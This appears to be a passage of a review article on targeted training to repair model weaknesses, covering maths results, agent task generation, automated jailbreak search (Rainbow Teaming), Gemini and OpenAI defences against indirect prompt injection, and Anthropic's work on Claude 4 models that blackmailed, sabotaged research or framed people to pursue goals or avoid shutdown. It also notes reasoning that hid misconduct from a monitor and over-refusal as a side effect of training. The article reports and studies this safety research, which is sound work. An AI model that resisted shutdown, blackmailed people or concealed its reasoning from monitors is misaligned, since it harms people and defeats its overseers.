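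In another experiment, the researchers reported accuracy for each branch of mathematics before and after targeted training. The answers to the new problems came from a model that was weaker overall but better in some branches.

| Branch | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate algebra | 58.7 | 64.4 |
| Precalculus | 63.2 | 74.6 |
| Geometry | 66.8 | 67.5 |
| Counting and probability | 71.2 | 80.4 |
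| Number theory | 86.4 | 95.1 |
| Prealgebra | 87.7 | 90.5 |
| Algebra | 93.8 | 97.7 |

The weakest branch improved and no branch got worse, which resembles the "failures removed" result in the four-region table. Some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the targeting, and the results cover only mathematics.

The results were weaker when a 14-billion-parameter model wrote and checked its own practice problems. Its average score rose by only 1.2 points, and its accuracy on the 2025 competition, averaged over 32 attempts, fell from 22.3 to 17.8 per cent. Liang and colleagues think the original training data already suited that competition unusually well. If so, the new problems diluted useful practice.

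### Rules that no task has tested

Many agents work through a long series of steps, whereas a maths problem needs only one answer. *SENTINEL* (2026) creates training tasks for agents that use tools and talk to customers under a company's written rules, such as a bank's. It runs each task several times. If the agent always succeeds, the method writes a harder version. If the agent always fails, a language model diagnoses the problem and writes an easier version. If the agent sometimes fails, the method groups the failures by type and writes new tasks for each type.

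A fourth process writes tasks to test rules that no training task has used, to find weaknesses that past failures cannot reveal. For example, a bank's agent that has never handled a disputed payment on a joint account would have no failures of that kind on record. The process can reach such unseen strata because the rules are already written down, so it helps less with situations they don't cover.

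*TRACE* (2026) starts from the observation that one missing skill can cause failures in many different tasks. For example, an agent that doesn't check whether its changes worked might fail at both booking flights and editing spreadsheets. Clustering by topic would separate these failures. The method builds a training environment for each missing skill and trains an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, in each one. It then combines the adapters in a single model. Separate adapters should reduce the conflict that arises when all regions share the same parameters, although the combined model could still apply the wrong adapter to a task.

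### Training on an archive of attacks

Safety failures are harder to sample from ordinary use, because they may occur only when someone is trying to cause them. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) searches for prompts that make a model give harmful answers. It uses a grid in which each cell combines a type of harm with a style of attack. Like MADRID's search of the football pitch, it alters stored examples and keeps the most effective one in each cell. After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small model from Meta, about 92 per cent of the 100 cells held a successful prompt. This figure does not measure how often the model fails with ordinary users.

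Different cells can also expose the same weakness. Samvelyan notes that a prompt that works for one type of harm may need only small changes to work for another. When the researchers removed a filter that rejects near-copies, the success rate rose to 99 per cent but the prompts became much more alike. An engineer could then count similar prompts as evidence of separate weaknesses.

To repair the model, the researchers ran the search 15 times and collected 1,500 prompts. With the help of a larger model, they wrote safe refusals for the prompts from 12 of the searches and trained the small model on them. The attack success rate on the remaining 300 prompts, which were kept for testing, fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent. The success rate of a different automated attack method fell from 14 to 0 per cent on a standard set of harmful requests.

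The researchers then repeated their search against the retrained model and succeeded in 39 per cent of cells. Retraining had therefore removed more than half of the weaknesses the search could find. The held-out prompts had made the repair look almost complete because, although they were new to the model, they came from searches against the old version. The researchers expect further rounds of search and training to help, though such rounds helped only partly for KataGo.

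### Malicious instructions in emails and web pages

An agent that reads email or web pages is also exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's request. For example, an agent summarising a user's inbox might send private information to a stranger.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these injections. The researchers created varied conversations, inserted attacks that had worked, and paired each conversation with a response in which the model continued the user's task. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs and also trained it on attacks with reinforcement learning. To test whether the defence carried over to new tools, they trained on attacks through email but not through a calendar.

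On 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92 per cent on the old model to 18 per cent on the new one. The fine-tuning data had included none of the five tools in this test. The researchers then used three automated methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5. Two produce attacks in ordinary language, and the third, beam search, tries strings of random text. The table gives the success rate of each method's best attack.

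| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average over all six tests fell by 47 points. But a real attacker can choose the best method, and the best method against the calendar still worked almost every time. The training carried over to a tool not used in training against two methods, but barely against the third. The researchers point out that testing only the old attacks would have been misleading. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than 2.0, and Google found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

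An earlier comparison on Gemini 2.0 covered eight defences and three attack methods. In 16 of the 24 cases, attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as attacks developed without the defence. In the other eight they did worse, perhaps because the defence interfered with the search for attacks without making the model safer. A thorough test therefore needs both kinds of attack.

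Adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information may have worked better than more training would have. With the warning, the strongest calendar attack succeeded 10.8 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 per cent on Gemini 2.5. But such a warning can also stop the agent from sharing information when the user wants it to.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for a publicly released agent that controls a web browser. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. The attacker tries each attack in a simulator, sees how the agent reasons and acts, and revises the attack. OpenAI then trains the agent on the best attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed, and so oversamples the agent's discovered weaknesses. OpenAI reports no success rates from before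 and after this training, and it considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) gives figures for later models. It describes an attacker trained against a varied group of defending models, which learned to resist at the same time. The attacker found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of a set of new scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to the accompanying paper, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacks were one part of a training mix that covered a wide range of other tasks.

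TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the main version of GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05 per cent of the attacker's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and on 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks. Averages like these can hide a weak region. OpenAI says that one class of direct attack, which had worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1, now worked less than 10 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement, but the 10 per cent limit is still 200 times the overall rate for direct attacks.

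OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, so the success rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. These rates are per attempt, and attackers can try repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would fall from about 98 per cent to about 19 per cent.

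Most of these figures come from the kind of attacker that supplied the training data. GPT-Red had finished its own training before OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6, so it was not a newly trained adversary. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra with attackers it had kept out of training, which tried to make the model help with harmful requests. Some could adapt during a conversation, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt within a given budget. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from those in training. This is stronger evidence of general resistance than the success rates on familiar attacks, but it is not the same as training a new attacker against the finished model.

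### Teaching the reasons behind good behaviour

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to fix failures that occurred without an outside attacker. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions to pursue a goal or avoid being shut down. The main measure was the average rate of such behaviour across three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

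The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training on similar scenarios. They generated tens of thousands and kept about 10,000 records in which the model behaved well. They then tried responses that also discussed the model's ethical reasons for its choice. Finally, they replaced the scenarios with conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

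| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good choices | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good choices with ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on similar scenarios nearly eliminated the behaviour in the test but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which look for misconduct in a wider range of situations. Training on the advice conversations matched the best test score with one twenty-eighth as much text, and also produced the best result on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

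Anthropic had seen this pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test and almost never used blackmail in it. In situations far from its training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. The narrow training was risky because it removed a visible sign of the underlying problem without fixing most of that problem.

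The advice data covered a different subject from the scenarios, and Claude had also rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19 per cent, little better than with no additional training. The benefit therefore depended heavily on the quality of the explanations, and the experiment doesn't show how much came from moving away from the test scenarios.

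Kutasov and colleagues traced the original failures to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversations without tools and so had not taught the model how to behave when it could act by itself. They later added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of these conversations. The tools were never useful for the task, yet the model's behaviour in the three scenarios improved faster during training. The availability of tools was part of the state, and dividing the training data by topic would have missed it.

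They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can change what a model learns from identical examples. Two models given the same fine-tuning ended up with different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour they had been trained on first. The effect of targeted examples may therefore depend on what the model has already learned about the reasons for them.

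These results come from one company's models and tests. The audits also cover a limited set of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

### Losses outside the target

Several of these studies checked whether targeted training damaged other abilities. After training on refusals in *Rainbow Teaming*, accuracy fell from 22.4 to 21.9 per cent on school maths problems and from 41.2 to 40.5 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, while a helpfulness score fell from 0.518 to 0.513. These drops are small, and the researchers expect that mixing in ordinary helpful conversations would prevent the drop in helpfulness. But none of the three tests was designed to measure whether the model refuses harmless requests that resemble attacks, which is the most likely side effect of training only on refusals.

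Google's main evidence is that Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard at its launch. A single overall score can't show whether the model became too suspicious of, for example, emails that contain legitimate instructions. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for this kind of problem more directly, using tasks designed to detect unnecessary refusals, and found no loss of normal capabilities. It also found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. However, Astra's written reasoning was less likely to reveal misconduct to a monitor. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to the training against attacks.

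Category averages can also hide changes in results on individual tasks. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) counted these changes in nearly 6,000 runs of office agents, with and without written instructions for particular skills. They defined a regression as a task that the agent solved without the instructions but failed with them, much like the negative flips in image classification.

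Regressions were so common that the best sets of instructions stood out mainly for causing fewer of them, rather than for fixing more failures. The agents received instructions rather than new training, so the size of the effect may differ after retraining. Tank and Nama also found that most of the instructions explained how to carry out a procedure, although procedural errors were the least common source of failure. The agents more often failed because they misread their situation or didn't check their results.
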